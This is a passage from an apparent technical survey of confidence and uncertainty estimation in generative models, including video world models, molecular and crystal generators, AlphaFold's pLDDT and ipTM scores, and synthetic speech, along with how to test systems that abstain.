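Some systems clarify vague requests before generating an image. *Proactive Agents for Multi-Turn Text-to-Image Generation Under Uncertainty* (2024) describes one that keeps a graph of what the user probably wants and how uncertain each part is. It asks the user questions, updates the graph and the prompt with the answers, and passes the new prompt to an ordinary image generator.

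*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model trained to choose clarifying questions. It defines the value of a question as the expected quality of the best picture after hearing the answer, minus the expected quality of the best picture without asking. Suppose someone wants a picture of a family at breakfast for a furniture catalogue, and the table is equally likely to be wood or glass. If a picture with the right table scores 1 and one with the wrong table scores 0.4, guessing scores 0.7 on average and asking scores 1, so the question is worth 0.3. If two foods are also equally likely, but the wrong one lowers the score only to 0.9, asking about the food is worth 0.05, so the assistant should ask about the table first.

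The assistant doesn't know these values in advance, so it learns them through reinforcement learning. The researchers took detailed image descriptions, hid some of the details and rewrote the rest as short requests. A second language model played the user and answered only what the assistant asked. The reward was the share of hidden details that appeared in the assistant's final prompt. In 456 sessions with 76 people, the trained assistant asked fewer questions than the untrained one and produced pictures closer to the reference images.

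This training covers only requests with missing details, but a question would often suit requests that contradict the picture too. Someone who asks an editor to dry the third pond when there is only one may have miscounted or uploaded the wrong picture. The editor could reply that there is only one pond and ask whether to dry it. VisTA's explanations would supply the first half of that reply, but it isn't trained to follow a refusal with a question.

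## Estimating confidence in generated video

Like most image generators, video models don't report how likely their output is to be right. Researchers at Princeton University have developed two methods for estimating this. S-QUBED (October 2025) generates 100 videos from a text prompt and uses them to calculate a single uncertainty score for that prompt. C3 (December 2025) works inside a model that predicts what a robot's camera will show, and estimates which parts of each frame are wrong. The survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) describes both methods and calls uncertainty estimation for image and video models largely underexplored.

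### How S-QUBED scores a prompt

S-QUBED needs only a model's finished videos, so it can in principle work with closed commercial models. Mei and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. A language model writes ten more specific versions of the prompt. "A cat doing something" might become "a black cat jumping" or "a cat eating on a couch".
2. An embedding model converts the ten versions into lists of numbers. The entropy of these embeddings is the aleatoric uncertainty, meant to capture how vague the prompt is.
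3. The video model generates ten videos from each detailed prompt.
4. A second embedding model converts the videos. S-QUBED computes the entropy of each group of ten and averages the results. This is the epistemic uncertainty, meant to capture what the video model hasn't learned.
5. The sum of the two entropies is the prompt's total uncertainty.

Computing an entropy requires a probability distribution, and S-QUBED uses the von Mises-Fisher distribution, which resembles a bell curve for directions. If every embedding is scaled to length 1, the embeddings are points on a sphere, and the density at a point x is

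C(κ) × exp(κ × μ · x).

Here μ is the average direction, κ measures how tightly the points cluster around it, and C(κ) makes the total probability 1. The entropy is

−ln C(κ) − κ × W(κ),

where W(κ) is the length of the average of all points drawn from the distribution. It is 0 if they point in every direction equally and close to 1 if they nearly coincide.

On a sphere in three dimensions, the entropy falls from 2.53 nats at κ = 0 to 0.54 at κ = 10 and −1.77 at κ = 100; the entropy of a continuous quantity can be negative. Real embeddings have many more dimensions, and S-QUBED first compresses the text embeddings to avoid numerical problems.

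Ten points is a small sample for such a fit. Even when the ten directions are random, their average has a length of about 0.3, so the fit will show some clustering where there is none. This affects every prompt, so it distorts the size of the scores more than their ranking.

### What the sum measures

Mei and colleagues present the sum as the entropy of the video given the original prompt. That is incorrect in general. The sum is the joint entropy of the detailed prompt and the video, and the correct relation has a third term:

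H(video) = H(video | detailed prompt) + H(detailed prompt) − H(detailed prompt | video).

The last term is the uncertainty about the detailed prompt that remains after seeing the video. The published proof loses this term by replacing the logarithm of a sum with the logarithms of its separate parts. The sum is the probability of the video, added up over all the detailed prompts that could have led to it.

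Suppose the detailed prompts ask for a black cat or a white cat with equal probability, so their entropy is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. If the video model produces the requested colour, the videos vary in the same way and the sum is correct. If it produces the same video whichever colour is requested, the video entropy is 0, but S-QUBED still gives 0.69. The score is therefore too high when the added details don't affect the video. With continuous embeddings, the missing term can also be negative, which would make the score too low.

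The two entropies also come from different embedding models, and the size of an entropy depends on the embedding's dimensions. A difference of 1 in the text entropy may therefore not be equivalent to a difference of 1 in the video entropy, so the weight of each in the total is largely arbitrary. Measuring the spread of all 100 videos together would avoid both problems without generating more videos.

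S-QUBED's epistemic term counts harmless variety as a lack of knowledge. Ten good videos of the same detailed prompt can differ, like the ten napping cats in the first section. In *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Diffusion Models*, Gupta, Meyer and colleagues (2026) similarly find that existing methods for diffusion models often mix the two kinds of uncertainty. Generative Uncertainty, described earlier for images, reduces the problem by keeping the starting noise fixed.

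Consistent errors cause the opposite problem. Ten videos that all showed "Jeff Einstein" as Albert Einstein would give a low epistemic term.

### Testing S-QUBED with Kendall's τ

To test the scores, Mei and colleagues check whether prompts with higher uncertainty get less accurate videos. They use Kendall's τ, which compares every pair of prompts:

τ = (pairs ranked in the same order − pairs ranked in opposite orders) ÷ all pairs.

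Suppose four prompts, from least to most uncertain, have accuracies of 0.9, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.5. In five of the six pairs, the more uncertain prompt is less accurate, so τ = (1 − 5)/6 = −0.67. A perfect uncertainty score would get −1 and a random one about 0. τ depends only on order, so it can't be used to set a cut-off.

The prompts were captions of real videos from two collections, Panda-70M and VidGen-1M. Accuracy was the average CLIP similarity between the generated videos and the real video the caption described. The correlation was negative in both collections, but it was significant at the 99% level on Panda-70M and only at the 89.9% level on VidGen-1M, short of the customary 95%. VidGen-1M's captions are mostly detailed, so there was less vagueness to detect.

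A statistically significant correlation can still be weak. With 200 prompts, a τ of about −0.12 is enough for significance at the 99% level, and with 1,000 prompts, −0.05 is. A τ of −0.12 means the more uncertain of two prompts is the less accurate one 56% of the time, which is only slightly better than chance.

Mei and colleagues also tested the two terms separately, each on prompts where the other was low. On Panda-70M, the aleatoric term reached the 94.5% level and the epistemic term 98.3%. On VidGen-1M, they reached 92.3% and 91.7%. Only one of the four results exceeds 95%, so the evidence that S-QUBED separates the two kinds of uncertainty is weak.

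Using CLIP as the accuracy measure makes the results harder to interpret. Mei and colleagues tested four candidate measures on ten Panda-70M prompts that people had ranked by vagueness, and chose CLIP similarity because it was the only one that fell significantly as the prompts became vaguer. They then used it to test a score that partly measures vagueness, so some correlation was to be expected.

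Similarity to one real video is also a poor measure of accuracy when the prompt is vague. If the prompt is "a cat doing something" and the real video shows a sleeping cat, a good video of a jumping cat will get a low accuracy score even though it fits the prompt. Having people judge whether each video fits its prompt would be a better measure.

All the videos came from one model, NVIDIA's Cosmos-Predict2, which makes a picture from the prompt and then animates it. Mei and colleagues considered Google's Veo 3, but they could make only 5 to 20 videos a month with it, so scoring a single prompt would have taken at least five months. They also assembled about 40,000 Cosmos-Predict2 videos into a dataset for testing other methods.

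The prompt half of S-QUBED's uncertainty estimate takes much less compute, since it needs only ten rewritten prompts and their embeddings. A service could compute it before generating any video and ask the user for details when the uncertainty is high. But this half depends entirely on the language model and the embedding model, so it would be the same however good the video model was.

### How C3 scores each part of a video

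A robot can preview the results of its movements with a video model that researchers call a world model. The model takes the current camera picture and a list of planned movements, and generates a video of what should happen. As with restored images, researchers can compare the generated video with a correct answer, because the robot can carry out the movements and record the result.

C3, the method in *World Models That Know When They Don't Know*, adds a small probe network to such a model. The model generates the video in a compressed form, as a grid of numbers for each frame. The probe reads activity from a late layer of the model, along with the planned movements, and estimates for each number in the grid the probability that

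|generated value − true value| ≤ ε,

where ε is the largest acceptable error. The researchers built three versions.

The fixed-scale version uses one error threshold, ε, chosen before training, and minimises the Brier score. If ε is 0.5, a value with an error of 0.3 counts as accurate and one with an error of 0.6 counts as inaccurate.

The multi-class version divides the possible errors into ranges and gives each range a probability. Its penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the range containing the actual error.

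The continuous-scale version takes ε as an input, so a user can choose a strict or lenient standard after training. During training, it receives values of ε drawn at random from 28 settings between 0.1 and 1. Training with the Brier score and training with a logarithmic penalty gave ECEs that differed by only about 0.0003.

All these penalties are proper scoring rules, but they guarantee calibration only if training finds the best possible probe, and only for situations like those in the training data.

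Training saves computation by using a single denoising step instead of generating complete videos. It compares the direction the model predicts at that step with the correct direction, and converts the difference into an error in the compressed video. The probe's training signal doesn't reach the video model, so learning to estimate confidence can't interfere with learning to generate.

The model with C3 produced video of about the same quality as an ordinary model. On SSIM, which measures structural similarity to the real video, the model with C3 scored 0.76 and the ordinary one 0.75. On PSNR, which measures pixel accuracy, they scored 18.6 and 18.4, and on LPIPS, which measures perceived difference, both scored 0.28.

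### Heat maps

Confidence values for a compressed video are hard for a viewer to interpret, so C3 turns them into colours. It compresses plain red, green and blue frames with the video model's own encoder, blends the results according to the confidence at each point, and decompresses the blend into a picture. Red marks the places where the model is unsure whether its prediction is accurate.

In one generated video, a robot reaches for a pot and a green object appears in its gripper from nowhere, then changes shape and colour. C3 marked the object in red. It also marked a carrot that appeared from nowhere and a soft toy that deformed impossibly.

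C3 also marked the area hidden behind the robot's arm as uncertain while the arm grasped a spoon. This is sensible even though the area isn't a hallucination, because several things could be behind the arm and the camera image may not be enough to determine which. C3's uncertainty estimates therefore combine gaps in what the model has learned with information missing from the image.

### How well C3's confidence tracks errors

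The main tests used 110 recordings from Bridge, a dataset of a WidowX robot arm performing tasks. The researchers measured the correlation between confidence and error with Shepherd's Pi, a rank correlation that first removes outliers. For a useful confidence score, the correlation should be clearly negative.

| Version | Correlation with error |
|---|---|
| Fixed-scale | −0.373 |
| Continuous-scale | −0.172 |
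| Multi-class, full range of errors | positive |
| Multi-class, errors up to 0.2 only | −0.130 |

The multi-class version was more confident where the error was larger. The researchers attribute this to a lack of training examples with large errors, since most patches were nearly right. The correlation between confidence and error became negative when they limited the range to errors of 0.2 or less, but that range excludes the large errors, which users most need to find.

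The other two correlations are modest, though highly statistically significant. Squaring them suggests that confidence accounts for roughly 14% of the variation in error rankings for the fixed-scale version and 3% for the continuous-scale version. On DROID, a more varied collection recorded with a different robot arm and several cameras, the continuous-scale version's correlation was −0.149.

Calibration was better, with an expected calibration error of 0.073 on DROID and a largest gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.17 in any bin. But a probe that gave every patch the same confidence could be just as well calibrated without locating any errors. The heat maps show that C3 does locate errors, but they are selected examples.

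The researchers also compared C3 with the simplest alternative, generating the same video several times and measuring how much the results differ. This measure of uncertainty had a correlation of 0.42 with error, while C3's confidence had a correlation of −0.36 (the signs differ because one measures uncertainty and the other confidence). Repeated generation therefore ranked errors slightly better, but it repeats the step that takes the most computation.

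### Fifty unfamiliar situations

To test C3 on unfamiliar scenes, the researchers recorded 50 new robot trajectories in a toy kitchen, ten for each of five changes: unusual background objects such as a skeleton, coloured lighting, extra clutter, new objects to grasp, and a towel or toy attached to the gripper. The generated videos were visibly worse. Under extreme lighting, for example, the model recoloured the scene to look more like its training data, and C3 marked the recoloured regions as uncertain.

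The ECE in these situations was 0.10, so C3 remained fairly well calibrated, which is encouraging because calibration often fails on unfamiliar data. The paper presents this as a test of detecting unfamiliar inputs, but it supports this with heat maps and calibration errors and gives no detection rate. A developer who wanted to flag unfamiliar scenes would still need to know how many C3 would catch and how many familiar ones it would flag by mistake.

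C3 can also fail to flag uncertain regions in long videos, because the model uses only a limited number of earlier frames. If an invented object is no longer in those frames, the probe may stop marking it as uncertain.

### Choosing between S-QUBED and C3

| | S-QUBED | C3 |
|---|---|---|
| What it scores | A whole prompt | Each patch of each frame |
| Access needed | Finished videos only | The model's internal activity |
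| Preparation | None | Training on recordings of real outcomes |
| Extra work per request | About 100 videos | One small network |
| Can locate an error | No | Roughly |
| Treats vague prompts separately | Yes, imperfectly | No |

S-QUBED takes too much computation for routine use, and it scores the prompt, so it can't show which of the 100 videos is best. It is better suited to research, such as finding subjects that a model handles poorly. PUNC's approach for images, which compares a caption with the prompt, would require generating far fewer videos, although Mei and colleagues consider PUNC itself unsuitable for video.

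C3 uses little enough compute to run on every video, but only a model's developer, or someone with its weights, can add it. It also needs a correct video for each training example. A robot's recordings provide one, but an ordinary text prompt has many correct videos, and a patch that differs from one of them isn't necessarily wrong.

### Robot training that uses confidence scores

Neither Princeton study uses its score to withhold a video or stop a robot's plan. The closest follow-up to C3, *ConfAL-WM* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), doesn't either. It uses a similar probe to choose training data, taking more examples from tasks where the model is uncertain.

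The probe's predicted risk for each patch had a rank correlation of 0.54 with actual error, higher than in the C3 study, and its AUROC for finding the worst 5% of patches was 0.76. The 5% of patches rated riskiest and the 5% that were really worst had an overlap of only 0.13 (patches in both groups divided by patches in either), so about 23% of the patches rated riskiest were truly among the worst, compared with 5% by chance. A probe like this can direct attention to part of the picture, but it can't reliably outline an error.

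Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, use confidence when a robot's control program practises inside a world model. If the generated video is wrong, the program can earn a reward for something that would fail in reality. HaWMPO therefore scores each eight-frame piece of video for hallucination and reduces its reward:

new reward = (1 − α × hallucination score) × reward.

With α = 0.3 and a hallucination score of 0.5, a reward of 1 becomes 0.85. On 50 video clips labelled by people, the hallucination scores had an AUROC of 0.94. A standard measure of image quality had an AUROC of 0.31, worse than chance, so sharpness did not indicate accuracy.

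Reducing the rewards raised the average success rate on three groups of simulated tasks from 60.9% to 63.7%. The success rate for one group fell slightly with α = 0.3 and improved only with α = 1. On a real robot, 32 of 40 attempts succeeded, compared with 29 of 40 for the same approach without the hallucination scores, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

### Stopping or changing a robot's plan

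Some robot studies set a cut-off on a world model's uncertainty, though they use smaller models that predict compressed camera images. In *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) trained such a model only on recordings of a two-armed robot handling data-centre cables normally, so high uncertainty suggests that something unusual is happening. They used conformal prediction to set the cut-off, aiming to flag at most 15% of normal recordings.

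The monitor classified 92% of 16 test recordings correctly, averaged over 32 ways of choosing the calibration data. In one failure, uncertainty rose before the robot dropped the cable, early enough in principle to intervene. But it also rose during abandoned attempts to grasp the cable, which were not failures. The calibration set had seven recordings, so under the rule in the section on cut-offs, the highest possible target would have been 7/8, or 87.5%. Because the test used recordings of a robot steered by a person, the monitor never intervened.

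*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) uses conformal prediction to calibrate a cut-off on a world model's uncertainty, then uses that cut-off to steer a real robot arm away from situations unlike the model's training data. This is the closest case to abstention, though the filter replaces a risky movement with a safer one instead of declining the task.

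*CAPEX* (2026) describes a robot that cuts its plans short when confidence is low. A vision-language model proposes a series of positions for the arm and outputs a confidence score for reaching each one. The system recalibrates these scores using the robot's past successes and failures. The robot carries out the plan up to the first later position whose score is below a cut-off, then looks again and makes a new plan. CAPEX's scores come from the vision-language model, not from a video, but a similar rule could end a plan where confidence in a predicted video drops too low.

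### Confidence in the decision

A robot may not need an accurate video to make a good decision. If it has to choose which way to push a block, a blurred background is harmless, while a small error in the block's final position could be decisive. Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, therefore score the decision. Their method, CURE, compares the planned action with each alternative:

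certificate = predicted advantage − model error × coverage gap.

The coverage gap is large if the training recordings contain few examples of either action. Suppose the videos predict an advantage of 0.3 and the model error is 0.1. With a coverage gap of 2, the certificate is 0.1, so the advantage remains positive after accounting for model error. With a gap of 5, the certificate is −0.2, so the prediction can't be trusted. CURE certifies a decision if the certificate stays above a small negative tolerance for every alternative that the recordings cover well enough.

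In a simulated task of pushing blocks on a table, CURE certified 22% of decisions. Kim and colleagues measured regret, which is 0 for the best available action and averages 1 for a random one. Regret averaged 0.06 for the certified decisions and 0.38 for the rest. Selecting the same share by PSNR instead picked out worse decisions, with an average regret of 0.49, compared with 0.26 for the others.

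C3 may be a poor way to approve robot plans. PSNR measures how closely a generated video matches a real one, and C3 predicts a similar kind of match. If closeness over the whole frame doesn't identify good decisions, an estimate of that closeness probably won't either. Confidence in the patches around the gripper and the object might be more useful, but nobody has tested this with C3.

When CURE can't certify a decision, it generates more videos of each competing action if the recordings cover those actions. Otherwise, it has the robot try the rarely recorded actions and retrains the model. With the poorest coverage, 300 new recordings reduced regret from 0.73 to 0.29. This suits a laboratory, but a robot at work also needs a fallback in the meantime. The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists options including previewing fewer steps ahead, switching to a simpler control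 program and stopping safely.

A developer could set a cut-off for such a response by running recorded plans through the world model and checking which confidence levels preceded failures. The cut-off would need rechecking once the robot started using it, because a planner picks the actions whose predicted results look best, and some look good only because the model is wrong about them. The survey warns that this can make ordinary calibration fail, and recommends retesting confidence after every update to the control program.

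## Confidence in generated molecules, proteins, time series and speech

Researchers can check whether a generated molecule obeys the rules of chemical bonding, whereas a picture of a cat has no single right version. They can also compare a predicted protein with one measured in the laboratory, and synthetic speech with its script. Unlike the FID, these checks show which individual outputs are wrong. Developers can then use the results as labelled examples to train a confidence score or choose a cut-off.

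### Small molecules

Diffusion models can generate a molecule as a set of atoms with positions in space. Some results are chemically impossible, for example because a carbon atom has five bonds. Seij, Naesseth and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Molecular Diffusion Models*, score each molecule by how much the network's noise predictions vary:

1. Generate the molecule as usual.
2. At selected steps, draw several versions of the network's final layers from a Laplace approximation, as in the image methods described earlier.
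3. Have each version predict the noise in the same unfinished molecule, and compute the variance of the predictions.
4. Average the variance over the steps, the atoms and the numbers that describe each atom.

Unlike Generative Uncertainty, this method never redraws the output. It measures variance only in the last 100 of 1,000 steps because earlier steps added little information.

The main test used 10,000 molecules generated by EDM, a model trained on QM9. QM9 is a collection of molecules with at most nine non-hydrogen atoms. A molecule counts as stable if every atom has a permitted number of bonds. The rank correlation between uncertainty and stability was −0.284, compared with −0.150 for a score based on the model's likelihood. For a second model, GeoLDM, the figures were −0.333 and −0.171.

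These correlations are weak, but they help when generating molecules takes little compute. Generating 20,000 molecules and keeping the 10,000 with the lowest uncertainty raised the share of stable molecules by about 10 percentage points, roughly as much as switching from EDM to GeoLDM. That share was therefore about 20 points lower in the discarded half than in the kept half. The share of distinct molecules fell by about one point.

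On GEOM-Drugs, a dataset of larger, drug-like molecules, neither filtering by uncertainty nor filtering by likelihood brought a meaningful gain. Seij and colleagues do not establish why. They suggest comparing molecules using embeddings from a pretrained network, much as Generative Uncertainty compares images using CLIP.

Seij and colleagues also ran a control that varied every weight by the same amount, whereas the Laplace approximation fits each weight's variation to the training data. The score's correlation with stability hardly changed, from −0.284 to −0.269. If the score measured what the model had not learned, removing the information about the training data should have weakened the correlation much more. They conclude that the score mostly measures sensitivity, meaning how much the predictions change when the weights change slightly. A high score is therefore poor evidence that the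 model needs more data on similar molecules.

The practical value is also uncertain, because ordinary software can already reject unstable molecules by counting the bonds in each finished one. An uncertainty score would be more useful if it predicted the results of slow or expensive tests, such as whether a drug candidate binds to its target, but Seij and colleagues did not examine this.

### Crystals

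Checking a proposed crystal can take days of computation or weeks in a laboratory, so a good confidence score would save more work here. In *Flowing with Confidence*, de Kruiff, Coscia and colleagues (2026) build such a score into a flow-matching model. In selected layers, they replace each trained weight θ with a bell curve centred on θ, with a standard deviation of α × |θ|. A small extra network chooses α from the layer's input and the current step. Training balances the usual prediction error against a penalty for moving α away from a preset level.

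Instead of drawing random weights and running the model several times, the method calculates the resulting variance with a formula. For one weight and an input with average μ and variance s²,

variance of output = θ² × s² + α² × θ² × (μ² + s²).

If θ = 2, μ = 3, α = 0.1 and the input is exact (s² = 0), the output is 6 with a variance of 0.36 (standard deviation 0.6). The next layer takes that variance as its input. At each step, the model moves in the average direction and records the variance, so a single run produces both the crystal and its score. This took 8% more computation than the ordinary model.

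To test filtering, de Kruiff and colleagues generated 2,500 crystals and estimated their energies with another machine-learning model. They counted a crystal as a success if its energy was less than 0.1 electronvolts per atom above that of the most stable competing materials, and about 3% succeeded. They measured ranking by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the share of successes among the crystals kept, averaged over different cut-offs. A random ranking gets 0.03. Scores based on the variance alone got 0.03 to 0.04, and a classifier trained on labelled examples of the whole sequence of variances got 0.06.

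The classifier achieved twice the success rate of a random ranking, but on average more than nine in ten of the crystals it kept would still fail. This result comes from a single training run. The scores that need no labels barely helped, although the best of them reached 0.55 on a toy problem with two-dimensional points, against 0.06 for a random ranking.

The variance was more useful for editing. De Kruiff and colleagues returned to the step where it peaked, added noise and completed the crystal again. These edits succeeded 6 to 17 percentage points more often than edits from a random step. The peak seems to mark the point where generation settles on one structure, since the variance closely follows how strongly neighbouring paths spread apart or converge (a rank correlation of 0.96 over whole paths). As with molecules, the score measures sensitivity, which doesn't necessarily indicate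 a bad crystal.

### Time series

A time series is a sequence of measurements, such as hourly temperatures. Gupta and colleagues developed a method called FLARE to find implausible ones among a diffusion model's outputs. BayesDiff, described earlier for images, varies only the last layer of the network. FLARE picks weights at random from all layers, and updates the uncertainty at each step by the rule

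Var(next) = a² × Var(current) + b² × (variance in predicted noise caused by the weights).

Unlike BayesDiff's rule, this one leaves out the fresh noise added at each step, which produces legitimate variety.

The three tests used artificial curves: sine waves of two kinds, chirps (waves whose frequency changes) and damped waves (waves that die away). Gupta and colleagues kept the least uncertain half of the sine waves and the least uncertain quarter of the chirps. They then trained a classifier to distinguish generated curves from real ones. If filtering works, the classifier's accuracy should move towards chance, which is 50%. A fall from 70% to 55%, for example, would close 75% of the gap to chance.

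| Curves | BayesDiff | Last layer only | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sine waves | 13% | 47% | 93% |
| Chirps | 42% | 59% | 74% |
| Damped waves | 10% | −19% | 85% |

The paper's text gives 76% for FLARE on damped waves, which would still be far ahead. FLARE's consistent lead over the last-layer version suggests that earlier layers contain useful information. Seij and colleagues varied only the final layers of their molecular models, so including earlier layers might be worth trying on GEOM-Drugs.

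These are still easy cases, and Gupta and colleagues name more complex time series as future work. The gap measures the realism of a whole set, as the FID does for pictures, and doesn't measure how many good curves FLARE discarded.

### How AlphaFold learns to predict its error

Proteins are chains of amino acids, called residues, that usually fold into a particular shape. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shape from the sequence. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, uses a diffusion model and also predicts the structure of complexes of proteins with DNA, drugs and other molecules. It returns estimates of its own error with every structure.

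The best-known estimate is the pLDDT, a score from 0 to 100 for each residue. It predicts the LDDT, which measures how well a structure preserves the distances between nearby atoms. As *Characterizing the fragmentation of AlphaFold predictions* explains, the LDDT is the average of the shares of distances that are correct to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre). If 50%, 75%, 90% and 95% of the distances around a residue meet these four thresholds, its LDDT is 77.5.

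AlphaFold 2 produced a complete structure for each training example, and a separate part of the network, the confidence head, learned to predict that structure's LDDT against the experimental one. AlphaFold 3 uses diffusion instead, which trains on one denoising step at a time, so there is no finished structure to score. Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, solved this with a "mini-rollout". During training, the model generates a complete structure in a few large steps, and the confidence head learns to predict that structure's measured errors. C3, the video method from the last section, avoids the rollout by learning from the error of a single step.

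A predicted protein structure can have a high pLDDT and still be wrong overall, because two parts can each have the correct shape but the wrong position relative to each other. The predicted aligned error (PAE) estimates errors in these relative positions. For every pair of residues, it gives the expected error in one residue's position, in ångströms, when the predicted and true structures are aligned on the other.

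For complexes of several chains, AlphaFold condenses the PAE into a single score, the ipTM. It converts each error between chains into

1 / (1 + (PAE / d₀)²),

where d₀ depends on the length of the chains. With d₀ = 5, an expected error of 1 ångström gives 0.96, an error of 5 gives 0.5 and an error of 15 gives 0.1. The ipTM averages these values for each residue and takes the highest average.

### Cut-offs in practice

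AlphaFold returns a structure for the whole chain rather than abstaining, and users decide which parts to trust. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) applied AlphaFold 2 to almost every human protein and described two cut-offs, now standard, for pLDDT, the model's confidence score for each residue. Above 70, which covers 58% of the residues in human proteins, the backbone is generally right. Above 90, which covers 36%, about 80% of the side chains also point the right way. In a test on recently measured structures, pLDDT had a correlation of 0.73 with true accuracy.

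In illustrations of some predictions, Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues hid regions with a pLDDT below 50, which amounts to abstaining on part of an output. A low score can reflect disorder in the protein rather than a limitation of the model. Many proteins contain disordered regions, which have no fixed shape, and low pLDDT identified these with an AUROC of about 0.90. The most accurate response for such a region is that it has no single structure.

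Laboratories combine pLDDT and PAE scores. In *Unlocking the secrets of SARS-CoV-2 nsp3*, researchers studying a coronavirus protein treated folded regions with a pLDDT above 80 as ordered, and regions below 50 with no regular structure as potentially disordered. They then used the PAE to divide the ordered regions into separate units.

By default, Abramson and colleagues generated 25 AlphaFold 3 structures for each input and kept the one with the highest confidence. For antibodies bound to their targets, the top-ranked structure kept improving as they increased the number of random starting points to 1,000. But *Evaluating deep learning based structure prediction methods on antibody–antigen complexes* identifies choosing the best structure as a bottleneck. It finds that the ipTM formula would rank structures almost ideally if the PAE values were accurate, so the weakness is in those error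 estimates.

### Turning ipTM into a probability

Users often read an ipTM of 0.8 as an 80% chance of success, although AlphaFold's developers never trained the score to be a probability. Sagadinov, Viliuga and Elofsson (2026), in *Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality*, tested this reading with DockQ, which scores from 0 to 1 how well the predicted contact surface between two chains matches the measured surface. Biologists call a DockQ of at least 0.23 acceptable, at least 0.49 medium and at least 0.80 high quality. Fewer structures meet the stricter standards, so the same ipTM value cannot be the probability of success for each of the three.

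Their remedy is isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never falls as the ipTM rises. Suppose five structures, in order of rising ipTM, fail, pass, fail, pass and pass. The third fails despite having a higher ipTM than the second, so the method averages their outcomes and assigns the five structures probabilities of passing of 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. Sagadinov and colleagues fitted a separate curve for each standard, using AlphaFold 3's predictions for 7,045 antibody complexes, and tested the curves on 1,257 newer complexes. They also fitted curves to a general collection of protein complexes and applied them unchanged to 304 complexes from the AlphaFold database. The table shows the expected calibration error.

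| Standard | Antibodies: raw ipTM | Antibodies: calibrated | Database: raw ipTM | Database: curve from general collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 0.146 | 0.028 | 0.102 | 0.116 |
| Medium | 0.191 | 0.014 | 0.092 | 0.163 |
| High | 0.334 | 0.013 | 0.309 | 0.081 |

The raw ipTM ranked the antibody structures well, with an AUROC of about 0.93 for every standard, but was badly calibrated for high quality. Calibration fixed this on new antibodies. On the database, however, the curves from the general collection made calibration worse for two of the three standards. About 30 labelled complexes from the database itself were enough to improve on the raw ipTM's calibration.

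With calibrated probabilities, a laboratory can use the L/(1 + L) rule to decide which structures to pursue. To calibrate them, it needs measured structures of the kind it studies. It should count distinct complexes rather than individual predictions, because predictions for the same complex tend to succeed or fail together.

### Where AlphaFold's confidence misleads

AlphaFold 3 sometimes predicts a compact structure for a disordered region. Abramson and colleagues reduced this by adding to the training data predictions from an earlier version of AlphaFold, in which such regions usually appear as long loops. They report that the remaining invented structures typically have very low confidence. In *Hallucinations in AlphaFold 3 for Intrinsically Disordered Proteins*, Gopalan and Narayanan (2025) found exceptions. They chose 72 mostly disordered proteins and counted a residue as predicted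 to be ordered if its pLDDT, a confidence score, was above 70. They classed 22% of residues as hallucinations. That figure overstates how often AlphaFold 3 gives high confidence to an invented structure, because it also includes ordered residues with low scores. Changing the random seed hardly changed the scores, so repeated sampling would not have exposed the errors.

Some proteins have more than one shape. Cereblon is open on its own and closed when a drug binds to it, but AlphaFold 3 predicted the closed form in both cases. Ten samples of the protein without the drug were all closed. As with a language model's consistent mistakes, agreement among samples was no evidence that the answer was right.

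Confidence in a predicted structure is also not a reliable guide to other questions about the protein. *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (2026) tested AlphaFold 3's predictions of how mutations deform proteins and found that keeping only structures with a pLDDT of at least 90 did not improve accuracy. *A Comprehensive Benchmark of Computational Models for Antibody–Antigen Binding Affinity* (2025) compared AlphaFold 3's ipTM with experimentally measured binding strength and found an average correlation of −0.02. Discarding antibodies with a low ipTM may therefore be no better than chance at keeping the strongest binders.

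A cut-off chosen for one model may also fail on another. *Comprehensive evaluation of artificial intelligence-empowered approaches for protein–aptamer complex prediction* tested structure predictors on proteins bound to aptamers, short strands of DNA or RNA that attach to a target. A common rule treats predictions with an ipTM above 0.8 as high quality. Boltz-2, one of the predictors, gave nearly every complex a score above 0.8, including several with poor contact surfaces, so the rule would have rejected almost none of them. AlphaFold 3's scores followed accuracy more closely.

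Even with these faults, AlphaFold's confidence scores are far better developed than those for small molecules and crystals, probably because its confidence head was trained on many measured structures. Training a confidence head also suits other generators. *SimpleFold* (2025) describes a flow-matching protein model with a separate confidence module. The module's pLDDT scores had a correlation of 0.77 with true accuracy. A developer who can check enough outputs should try training a score on those checks before relying on variation in the weights.

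### Speech and other audio

For synthetic speech, the text to be read supplies the check. A developer can transcribe the recording with speech-recognition software and calculate the word error rate:

(wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words in the text.

If the transcript of a generated 20-word sentence has one wrong word and one missing, the word error rate is 10%. The system could generate the sentence again when the rate is above a cut-off, and withhold the audio if several attempts fail. Comparing the transcript with the input text resembles PUNC's comparison of captions with prompts.

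Transcription software may misspell an unusual name that the voice pronounced correctly, or transcribe a slurred word correctly from context, which hides the fault. A transcript also doesn't record tone, emphasis or whether the voice sounds like the intended speaker. A developer should therefore choose the cut-off using recordings that people have graded, and use a separate score for the voice. Music and sound effects usually have no script to check against.

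## Testing whether an abstaining system works

An abstaining system can fail by letting wrong outputs through or by withholding good ones. A developer can reduce one kind of failure by allowing more of the other, so a useful test measures both. A bad choice of requests, baseline or grader can also make a poor system look good.

### Defining a wrong output

The developer should first decide which outputs count as right, wrong or abstentions. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, the Qwen3-14B study described earlier, counted only the exact reply "IDK" as abstaining and treated empty or cut-off replies as errors. "Probably 1998, but I'm not sure" could be an error under that rule and an abstention under Kirichenko and colleagues' broader definition.

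Two people should then label the same 50 or so outputs independently. If they often disagree, the definition is too vague, and a difference between two systems may come from the labelling.

### Matching the requests

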